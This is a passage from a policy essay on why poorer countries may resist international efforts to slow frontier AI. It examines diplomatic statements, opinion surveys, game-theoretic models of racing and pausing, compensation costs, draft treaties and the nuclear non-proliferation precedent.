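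The gap may partly reflect the fact that Finland and Norway organised the appeal and probably found it easiest to approach their neighbours. Ten of the 15 rich signatories were European. But five of the roughly 30 rich countries outside Europe also signed, a much larger share than among poorer countries.

Many poorer countries had also only just begun to discuss AI internationally. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July, had never taken part in any discussion on AI (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). A foreign ministry with no AI specialists may need more than a few weeks to decide whether to sign such an appeal. By 20 November, 32 states had signed.

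In the appeal, the signatories asked companies to test models before release and to let independent experts evaluate them. They asked governments to share reports of serious incidents and to explore creating an international institution that could set standards and help verify compliance. Signing did not commit a government to a slowdown. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, went a little further at the launch, saying that development of the most advanced models had to proceed at a pace that let people stay in control, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026).

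The leaders also wrote that they wanted stronger oversight without widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. In November, the French-led *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) similarly described the goal as advanced AI that is safe and "widely available to all". Governments that want more control over AI thus seem to know that many others worry about access.

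### Blocs, summits and civil society

Poorer countries often negotiate in groups, and their joint statements have focused on development. The Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, met in Havana in 2023 and rejected technological monopolies that hold such countries back. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which African ministers endorsed in July 2024, lists reducing AI's risks as one of five priorities. The others are capturing its benefits, building skills and infrastructure, encouraging investment and co-operating across borders. In April 2025, African governments meeting in Kigali proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent.

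India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, focused on the dangers of the most advanced models. India organised its summit around "people, planet and progress", and only one of its seven working groups was about safe and trusted AI.

Leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, met in the same city in September. They promised access, safety, digital skills and international co-operation but "offered no restraint on frontier development", according to an opinion article in an Indian newspaper, *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (Mithun MK, 2026). Mithun MK wanted India to support a temporary pause that outsiders could verify, along with wider access to AI so that the pause would not "freeze the existing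 hierarchy".

The declaration's lack of a commitment to restraint is weak evidence of what BRICS members want. Diplomats usually settle most of a declaration before leaders arrive, and Amodei's essay on pacing had only just appeared. A joint text also has to satisfy every member. Two members, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, signed the Finnish–Norwegian call about a week later.

Delegates at China's main AI conference, in Shanghai in July, argued more directly against early controls. "Governance is not about regulating at the very beginning," said Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, who argued that countries first needed a chance to take part in the AI economy (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). This is a reason to delay rules in Mongolia, where few companies build AI, but it does not follow that laboratories in California or Shenzhen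 should be free of rules.

Smaller and poorer countries can also want more caution because they are badly prepared for an AI incident. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to digital security incidents, while low-income countries have six, Global Issues reports. He spoke before a summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown on 23 November. At the summit, the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and she wanted this to be a condition of buying the models.

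Participants in Bridgetown also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control, and proposed regional pools of AI chips that would give every country some computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair, similarly said that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety, but that it needed to spread to the Global South more quickly. A government can want frontier AI to develop more slowly and still want its own country to adopt AI faster.

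Campaigners in developing countries also differ in what they want from governments. Two civil society coalitions prepared a joint statement for the July dialogue in Geneva (Association for Progressive Communications, *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, 2026). Their five main demands included publicly owned computing power and the use of "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle from climate negotiations, but not slowing frontier AI. However, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts have called for a complete moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*).

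### China and the United States

China is an upper-middle-income country that builds some of the world's most capable models, so a slowdown would restrict its own companies. Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper good AI governance. He called for open and inclusive development, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026).

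The experts in Qi's article for the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, all treated the proposal as an attempt to protect American dominance. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," said Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst. Their suspicion had some basis, since Amodei had also urged the US government to tighten controls on chip exports to China.

Chinese experts gave other reasons at a forum in Hong Kong shortly before 3 December. Gao Wen, who directs a state-backed laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI, said that "development is paramount". *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he was nevertheless willing to restrict systems that could rewrite their own goals or exceed the limits of their design. Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on AI strategy, wanted evidence and markets to set the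 pace. He also called for mandatory reporting of incidents and compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation. Their views were therefore closer to the Finnish–Norwegian call than a simple rejection of slowing would be.

Eric Xu, rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, thinks Chinese developers may not be advanced enough to see the risks that American developers report. His solution was for them to "speed up their pace" until they could (Stan, 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*). Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, agreed that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous behaviour because their models are more advanced. If so, some of the disagreement between the two countries is about facts, and that part could shrink as Chinese models catch up.

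Income explains little of China's position. In the two-country example with logarithmic utility, a country consuming $10,000 per person, somewhat more than China does, has a risk limit of 42 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for a country with American consumption. If the poorer country also expected 4 per cent growth without AI for the next 20 years, its limit would fall to about 38 per cent. The model therefore implies that China and the United States should be about equally cautious.

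The US government has been at least as hostile to international controls as China's. In the 2025 Security Council debate on AI, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. American diplomats repeated this position at the Council in September 2026, while China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Trump has also dismissed the risk itself as a "hoax".

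Officials in Washington often cite competition with China as a reason not to slow AI. Qi reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold AI laboratories accountable but also thought it important to stay ahead. Even rich countries that take the danger seriously may refuse to slow down if they expect their rivals to keep going.

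The US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a system for notifying each other of incidents after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September. It is not clear whether either is operating.

### What do people in poorer countries think?

People in poorer countries seem more relaxed about AI in opinion surveys. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. In emerging economies, 57 per cent of people were willing to trust AI, compared with 39 per cent in advanced ones. In a 2024 Ipsos poll of 32 countries, 83 per cent of people in China, 80 per cent in Indonesia and 39 per cent in the United States thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks.

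Both surveys relied heavily on the internet. Ipsos warns that its samples in countries such as India, Indonesia and South Africa are more urban, better educated and richer than the population. In low-income countries, where only about a quarter of people are online, an online survey would miss most of the people whose poverty matters to the argument. The Melbourne researchers' "emerging" group also includes rich countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, because they followed the IMF's classification.

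Results are less consistent in surveys that reach people offline. In early 2025, the Pew Research Center interviewed more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries, in person in many of the poorer ones. About half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans, although both countries are rich. The US government dismisses the risk despite this public concern.

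Pew also found that people in richer countries knew more about AI. About half of adults in the United States and Germany had heard or read a lot about it, compared with 14 per cent in India and 12 per cent in Kenya. Low concern among people who have barely heard of AI is therefore weak evidence of how much risk they would accept.

The Lloyd's Register Foundation's World Risk Poll covers many more poor countries. In 2021, Gallup asked about 125,000 people in 121 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. People in East Asia were the most optimistic, while those in eastern, northern and southern Africa were among the most pessimistic. This is almost the opposite of what online surveys would suggest. However, Gallup asked before ChatGPT existed, when many people would have imagined robots or factory machines.

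All four surveys predate the AI incidents of 2026, so people may now be more worried. None asked how much extinction risk people would accept for faster growth, and most polls that ask directly about extinction or a slowdown have covered only Americans or Europeans. Questions about trust in AI are a poor substitute, because someone who trusts AI may think it is safe and might accept very little risk if they came to believe it was dangerous.

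### Five explanations

At least five motives could lead a poorer country's government to resist a slowdown. They differ in what would change its mind.

| Explanation | Example that fits it | What should make the government more willing to slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Higher tolerance of risk | No clear example | Higher income, or smaller expected gains from AI |
| Disbelief in the risk | Nigeria | Convincing evidence of danger |
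| Fear of exclusion | Pakistan | Guaranteed access to AI |
| Sovereignty | India | A real say in the rules and control at home |
| Alignment with a great power | Pakistan, in part | A change in the great power's position |

Of the possible explanations, higher tolerance of risk has the least support in what governments have said. This may be partly because ministers would not want to tell voters that they accept a higher risk to voters' lives, so we would expect few open statements even if the explanation were true. Few poorer countries signed the Finnish–Norwegian call, which fits this explanation but also fits the others.

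Nigeria's reference to paranoia suggests disbelief in the risk, as does Trump's description of it as a hoax. But disbelief cannot fully explain their positions. In 2023, Nigeria, India, Kenya and Rwanda signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did China and the United States. It recognised that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Governments change, and signing a declaration commits them to little, but Nigeria has at least been willing to acknowledge the danger when doing so did not appear to threaten its access to AI.

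Fear of exclusion fits more of the statements than any other explanation. Pakistan, Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of Congo all talked about who would get the technology and who would write the rules. The outgoing Biden administration gave them a recent example to worry about in January 2025, when it announced limits on how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy and exempted only 18 allies and partners. India, Kenya and Pakistan would all have faced restrictions. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply, but it showed how easily one government could ration AI for most of the world.

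A government might oppose a slowdown because it fears exclusion, however much or little risk it would accept. If Pakistan, for example, would accept at most a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe and believed the true figure was 10 per cent, it would want AI to slow down. It could still oppose a plan that let American companies keep their most advanced models and denied Pakistan the chips to build its own.

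Sovereignty is a separate motive because some governments would object to foreign control even if they had full access. India refused to join the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, partly because it allowed five countries to keep theirs. Jaishankar's defence of each nation's right to develop its own models follows the same tradition. But concern for sovereignty can also make a government more cautious, as when Mottley wanted a kill switch to turn foreign AI off.

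Alliances seem to have only a limited effect on what countries say about slowing AI. Pakistan is a founding member of China's proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, yet Dar took pacing seriously nine days after the Chinese foreign ministry had complained of fear-mongering. Kenya has been a formal security partner of the United States since 2024, yet its president signed a call for the kind of international institution that Washington rejects. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sided with Trump, but he has opposed most regulation throughout his career and may have taken that position without any encouragement.

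### Evidence that could tell them apart

A survey experiment would be the best way to separate risk tolerance from the other motives. Researchers could ask people in Malawi, Kenya and Germany to choose between faster and slower AI development, and tell everyone to assume the same chance of catastrophe. They could then randomly vary that chance, the extra growth, whether each country would get access, and who would make the rules. If poorer people accepted a higher risk for the same percentage growth when access and control were equal, that would directly support the theory. If the gap disappeared once the researchers guaranteed access, fear of exclusion would be the better explanation.

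It would help to interview people offline and to compare richer and poorer people within each country. A wealthy Kenyan and a poor Kenyan have the same government and allies, so foreign policy could not explain a difference in their views, though education still could, since the wealthy person would probably know more about AI.

Researchers could also ask officials privately how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. If Nigerian officials said 0.1 per cent and Norwegian officials said 10 per cent, income would hardly be needed to explain their disagreement about slowing AI. If both said 10 per cent and still disagreed, disbelief in the risk could not be the reason.

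Governments' future decisions will provide some evidence too. The Finnish–Norwegian call remains open for signature, and countries will discuss AI again at the second UN Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027 and at a summit in Geneva that June. If Pakistan signed soon after receiving a firm promise of chips or computing power, that would suggest it had mainly feared exclusion. If more of the poorer countries signed after another serious incident, without any new offer of access, that would probably mean they had doubted the danger before. The first clear example of what the theory predicts would be a country that had secure access, an equal vote and Norway's estimate of the risk, but still refused to slow down because it wanted the growth.

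## How would different risk limits affect an agreement to slow AI?

A poorer country's higher risk limit matters to an agreement only if the country can affect whether someone builds dangerous AI, which few poorer countries can do at present.

### Whose consent is needed?

The United States and China matter most to an agreement to slow AI. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could pace AI alone, argues that only American companies can produce a frontier model and that China has the only other serious AI sector. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

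The next group of countries makes the hardware. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them, and two or three companies make most of the specialised memory. These companies are all based in rich countries, whose governments could block or enforce an agreement.

Poorer countries have weaker forms of influence. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, but withholding minerals would slow AI down, so a government that wanted faster AI could at most threaten to withhold them to bargain for better terms. Poorer countries also have many votes at the UN. Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that any member can introduce a General Assembly resolution at any time. But these resolutions do not bind governments, and the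 United States and China can each veto binding ones in the Security Council.

A country could also shelter developers who moved to escape strict rules. The developers would need thousands of advanced chips and a lot of reliable electricity, so India or a Gulf state would be a more likely host than Malawi. These requirements could shrink as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take two years to train a model slightly smaller in scale than some of that year's leading ones. After four years of such progress, the same chips could match the result in about nine days, and an agreement to slow AI would then need many more governments to join.

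### When would self-interest lead states to pause?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to show that whether a state would keep racing regardless of what its rival did depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the prize. Critics of a moratorium often argue that every state would.

In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing makes a state more likely to build superintelligence first, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that harms both. A state that pauses still develops the technology, but safely and more slowly. The harm from a catastrophe, C, is expressed as a multiple of the gain from winning safely. The other inputs are the size of one state's lead, how much better it is to win than to lose, and how uncertain the technology is.

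If losing the race leaves a state no better off than it would be without AI, its risk limit determines C:

C = (1 − δ*) / δ*

In the two-country example with logarithmic utility, the rich country's limit of 36 per cent gives a C of 1.75, and the poor country's limit of 50 per cent gives 1. Putting risk limits into the model's formulas shows when each state would pause. The table assumes that the winner takes everything, uncertainty is low, and a leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

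| State's position | Pauses alongside a pausing rival if its limit is below | Pauses despite a racing rival if its limit is below |
|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival | 39% | 10% |
| Leader | any limit | 43% |
| Laggard | 22% | 6% |

Roussel and colleagues identify four possible situations. In "Safe Harmony", both states pause. In "Preemption", both race, even though they may know that racing could end in disaster. In "Trust", each would pause if it were confident that the other would too, so the outcome can depend on diplomacy. In "Subversion", the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, and the laggard races to overtake it.

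The analysis gives both states the same cost of catastrophe and leaves differing beliefs to later work, but its formulas can also be applied to states with different risk limits. Suppose the rich and poor countries in the example were equally good at building AI. The poor country, with a limit of 50 per cent, would race whatever its rival did. The rich country, with a limit of 36 per cent, would pause if the poor country did, but would not pause alone. Both would therefore race, with the less cautious state's choice determining the outcome.

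A very cautious state sometimes does better. If its risk limit were 8 per cent, it would pause whatever its rival did, and an equally capable rival with a limit of 30 per cent would then pause too. A rival with a limit of 50 per cent would instead use the pause to overtake it.

A state's position in the race can matter as much as its risk limit. If both states had a limit of 36 per cent but one was well ahead, the leader would pause and the state behind would race because it had more to gain. An observer might wrongly conclude that the state behind was willing to take more risk.

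The curvature of utility again makes a large difference. With γ = 2, the rich country's limit is 4.9 per cent and the poor country's is 8.7 per cent, and if they were equally capable, each would pause even if the other raced. Sharing the benefits would also help. If the loser received 30 per cent of the winner's gain, equally capable countries would pause together at any limit up to 55 per cent, and both countries' limits are within that range even with logarithmic utility.

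Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium may be closer than people commonly assume because governments have become more worried. Most of their evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, before the US government became so hostile to international controls. The states in their model also choose only once, and Roussel and colleagues expect adding more states to leave less room for a moratorium.

### Racing and pacing over time

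Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two profit-maximising companies that can watch each other and choose how fast to develop AI at every moment. Safety research advances at a fixed speed. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, both companies face a risk of disaster that would end their profits, and this risk grows or stays the same as the gap widens. Pacing means advancing only as fast as safety research does.

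The outcome depends on the level of risk:

- If it is low, the companies race, because the lost growth from pacing would cost them more than the danger.
- If it is intermediate, either racing or pacing can last. Each company would pace if its rival did, but would race against a rival that always raced.
- If it is high, pacing can last but permanent racing cannot, because even a company with a racing rival would gain by slowing down for a while.

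A company prefers joint pacing to joint racing if the effective risk of disaster per year is above the lower boundary, (1 − g)(α − β). Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible development, α is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If g is one half and α − β is 10 per cent a year for one company, that company prefers pacing when the effective risk is above 5 per cent a year. If α − β is 20 per cent for its rival, the rival prefers pacing only when the risk is above 10 per cent.

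At a risk of 7 per cent, the states disagree about whether to slow AI. Fudenberg and Koh prove a similar result for companies. When the risk is low enough that companies can credibly threaten to resume racing, companies that start level can keep to a slower pace permanently only if every one of them prefers it to racing. The company that gains most from speed can therefore prevent a lasting slowdown. Unlike the states, these companies differ in profits rather than poverty, and they lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

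Secrecy makes pacing harder. If companies learn about a rival's progress only when it releases a product, the rival can build up a large lead before they respond. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing lasts only if companies learn of each other's progress soon enough. Slower safety research and greater impatience also make racing more likely.

### What would it cost to compensate a poor country?

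The two countries disagree only about risks between their limits. Roussel and colleagues' 15 per cent risk is below both limits if γ = 1, so both countries would go ahead, and above both if γ = 2, so both would stop.

Suppose instead that γ = 1 and the one-time risk is 40 per cent. The rich country would prefer to stop AI permanently, which gives it 350 units of lifetime utility, compared with an expected 330 (60 per cent of 550) if it goes ahead. The poor country would prefer to go ahead, because it expects about 240 units with AI and about 200 without.

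To make stopping equally attractive, the rich country must give the poor one another 40 units. Permanently multiplying consumption by k adds log(k)/0.02 units, so k must be about 2.22. This requires a permanent transfer of 122 per cent of the poor country's consumption, starting at $2,440 a person a year and growing by 2 per cent a year in line with consumption.

The rich country gains 20 units from stopping, so it would give up as much as 33 per cent of its consumption, or $13,200 a person. If the populations were equal, compensating the poor country would cost it only 6 per cent. Poverty makes people in the poor country more willing to gamble, but it also makes them cheap for a rich country to compensate, because a dollar adds 20 times as much utility there.

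The range in which a deal is possible depends on the risk:

| Curvature | Risk | Poor country needs, per person a year | Rich country would pay at most, per person a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 37% | $3,650 | $2,700 |
| γ = 1 | 40% | $2,440 | $13,200 |
| γ = 1 | 45% | $980 | $24,500 |
| γ = 2 | 7% | $300 | $9,000 |

At a 37 per cent risk, the rich country barely prefers to stop and would not pay the poor country enough to stop too. The poor country would accept a much smaller payment at 45 per cent, because it barely prefers to go ahead. The risks in the γ = 2 case are closer to those many experts expect, and the deal there is much cheaper.

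Poorer countries have about three people for every person in a high-income country, so if everyone in them needed $2,440, each person in the rich countries would have to pay about $7,600. That is still less than the most they would pay, but the total would be about $10 trillion a year, more than 70 times the climate finance that developed countries raised in 2024. With γ = 2 and a 7 per cent risk, the total would be about $1.2 trillion.

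The calculation also assumes that AI goes ahead if the poor country refuses. Suppose instead that refusal created only a 10 per cent chance that someone would build AI there. The poor country would then join for about $170 a person, and the rich country would pay up to about $1,570. If refusal made no difference, the rich country would have no selfish reason to pay anything. The people of Malawi could still lose just as much if AI were stopped, but any compensation would depend on the rich country's sense of fairness.

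### Why might the deal fail?

Each side would have reason to doubt the other's promises. If the rich country stopped paying after ten years, the poor country would have received less than a fifth of the compensation it needed. It would also have little power to object if it had already given up its chips.

The rich country would need to be able to stop paying if the poor country broke the agreement. Receiving $2,440 a person would lower the poor country's risk limit only from 50 to about 45 per cent, so it would still want AI to go ahead at a 40 per cent risk if it could keep the money. Making the payments conditional would require inspections to check that the poor country was complying. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that limits on developing frontier AI can be verified and independently audited, which would make conditional payments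 more practical.

The rich countries would also have to agree on how much each would pay. Stopping AI would make everyone safer, including people in a country that paid nothing. Norway could reasonably expect the deal to survive without its contribution, but if every donor reasoned this way, there would be no deal. Fixed shares helped the ozone fund avoid this problem. Countries choose their own climate pledges, and these have recently collapsed.

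Poor countries would have reason to exaggerate how much risk they would accept. Nobody can observe a country's risk limit, and the payment depends heavily on assumptions that a government could dispute. If the poor country persuaded donors that it would have no growth without AI, its compensation at a 40 per cent risk would rise from $2,440 to about $10,100 a person. Donors could base payments on income and population instead, but would overpay some countries and fail to persuade others. Paying only countries able to host dangerous AI would be cheaper but would encourage others to acquire that ability.

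Domestic politics may be the largest obstacle. Voters in rich countries would see the payments every year but not the catastrophe they had avoided. AI companies and their investors would lose money. In the poor country, a transfer to the government might never reach the people who had given up a chance of faster growth.

### The 2025 draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote a full draft treaty to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe. They expect this could take decades, so their proposal is close to the permanent stop in the example.

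The draft treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². Countries would have to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a facility that inspectors could monitor. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training, which would gradually make the limits useless.

For poorer countries, the main benefit besides safety is continued access to AI that already exists. The draft encourages specialised work in areas such as medicine and climate modelling, and lets members buy AI chips from one another, with approval as the default. Members of the Executive Council would fund the regular budget, so most poorer countries would not have to.

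However, the council would start with only the United States and China, each with a veto. They could invite other countries to discussions or add them to the council. Every country in the agreement would have a representative in the division that interprets the research rules, but poorer countries would have no guaranteed vote on the council, unlike on the ozone fund's committee. Reviews of new models would not give members access to each other's models. The main articles also don't provide a fund to help poor countries buy chips or build power stations, or compensation for lost growth.

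The draft relies more on penalising countries that stay out. Suppliers would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members. Countries could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, attack data centres to stop someone from building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect that American and Chinese influence would attract nearly all other states. This may be true of countries that could not build AI anyway, but withholding chips from non-members is the kind of exclusion that Pakistan warned about. A government could also sign under pressure and then enforce the rules weakly.

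### Amodei's pacing proposals

Amodei set out three steps in September 2026. First, outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. Companies and governments in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds an outline for American legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

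These steps offer poorer countries continued progress at lower risk, but no payment or guaranteed share of the benefits. A democracy such as India or Kenya could take part in the second step, although neither has a leading AI company to regulate.

Poorer countries might still need little persuading to accept a short delay, because it sacrifices much less than a permanent stop. In the two-country example with γ = 1, the countries would disagree only about delays that reduced the risk very little. When going ahead immediately carries a 10 per cent risk, a two-year delay is worthwhile for the rich country if safety work cuts the risk to about 8.9 per cent, and for the poor country if it cuts the risk to about 8.3 per cent. When the initial risk is 40 per cent, the poor country should accept the delay for a cut of less than one percentage point, even though it would refuse a permanent stop.

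An agreement could also begin without poorer countries' consent. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with American regulation and expanding it internationally, and argues that slowing American companies would slow China too. But even passing American regulation is politically difficult. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

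### Shared revenue and guaranteed access

Governments could also share the income from AI. Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax", a surcharge on the units of text that AI models process. Governments would collect it where people use AI instead of where companies host it, so a country without advanced chips would still receive revenue. At 10 per cent, a company that billed a customer in Kenya $1 would owe the Kenyan government 10 cents.

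A tax on AI spending would raise little in the poorest countries. In a country of 20 million people where 1 per cent of the population spent $10 a month on AI, a 10 per cent tax would raise $2.4 million a year, or 12 cents a person. Companies might also raise their prices, in which case the country's own users would pay much of the tax. People who run open models on their own computers could be hard to tax.

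A token tax would also bring in more money the faster AI spread, so by itself it would give governments no reason to support a slowdown. A promised share of future AI profits would have the same problem unless it went only to countries that had kept to the agreed pace.

Guaranteed access to existing AI would more directly reduce the cost of slowing down. In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI adds 0.8 percentage points to developing countries' yearly growth. If existing systems could sustain that increase permanently, they would provide half of the 40 units that the poor country needs at a 40 per cent risk. The payment needed would then fall from $2,440 to $980 a person.

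Those gains would also require rich countries to help pay for electricity and internet connections, and to stop suppliers from cutting off access during unrelated disputes. Countries that already had good access would gain little from the offer.

### The nuclear bargain

Governments have tried before to exchange restraint for access to technology. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970, lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids other members from acquiring them. In return, its preamble says the benefits of nuclear technology "should be available for peaceful purposes to all Parties". Article IV recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy and calls for help that takes account of developing countries' needs. Article VI commits members to negotiate on disarmament.

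Poorer countries have received some of these benefits. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, also helps countries treat cancer, find groundwater and control pests. In the 1990s, it helped Tanzania eliminate the tsetse fly from Zanzibar's main island by releasing sterilised males. But its main fund for such projects receives only around €100 million a year for about 150 countries and territories.

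Far fewer countries have received nuclear power. About 30 operate power reactors, and South Africa is the only one in Africa. Cost explains much of this, but suppliers have also restricted some technology. In 1974, India tested a bomb using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and tightened their rules, especially for equipment that can make fuel for either reactors or bombs. Many developing countries saw this as a retreat from the promise in Article IV.

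The group later made an exception for India, which had never signed the treaty. From 2008, India could buy civilian reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons, so it got much of what the NPT offered without accepting the main restriction. The five recognised nuclear states have far fewer warheads in total than they did during the Cold War, but all five still have some.

Even so, 191 states have joined the NPT, and it probably helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. Many poorer members could not have built a bomb and were safer if their neighbours did not have one either, so they had good reason to join even if the promised technology never arrived.

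The same could be true of an AI agreement, but it would be harder to share useful AI without also sharing dangerous capabilities. An AI model that can design medicines might also help someone design a biological weapon, whereas a radiotherapy machine cannot easily be turned into a bomb. Suppliers could always cite safety as a reason to withhold the best systems. A country that gave up faster growth in return for access would therefore need a treaty that specified which systems it would receive, when, and who would pay.
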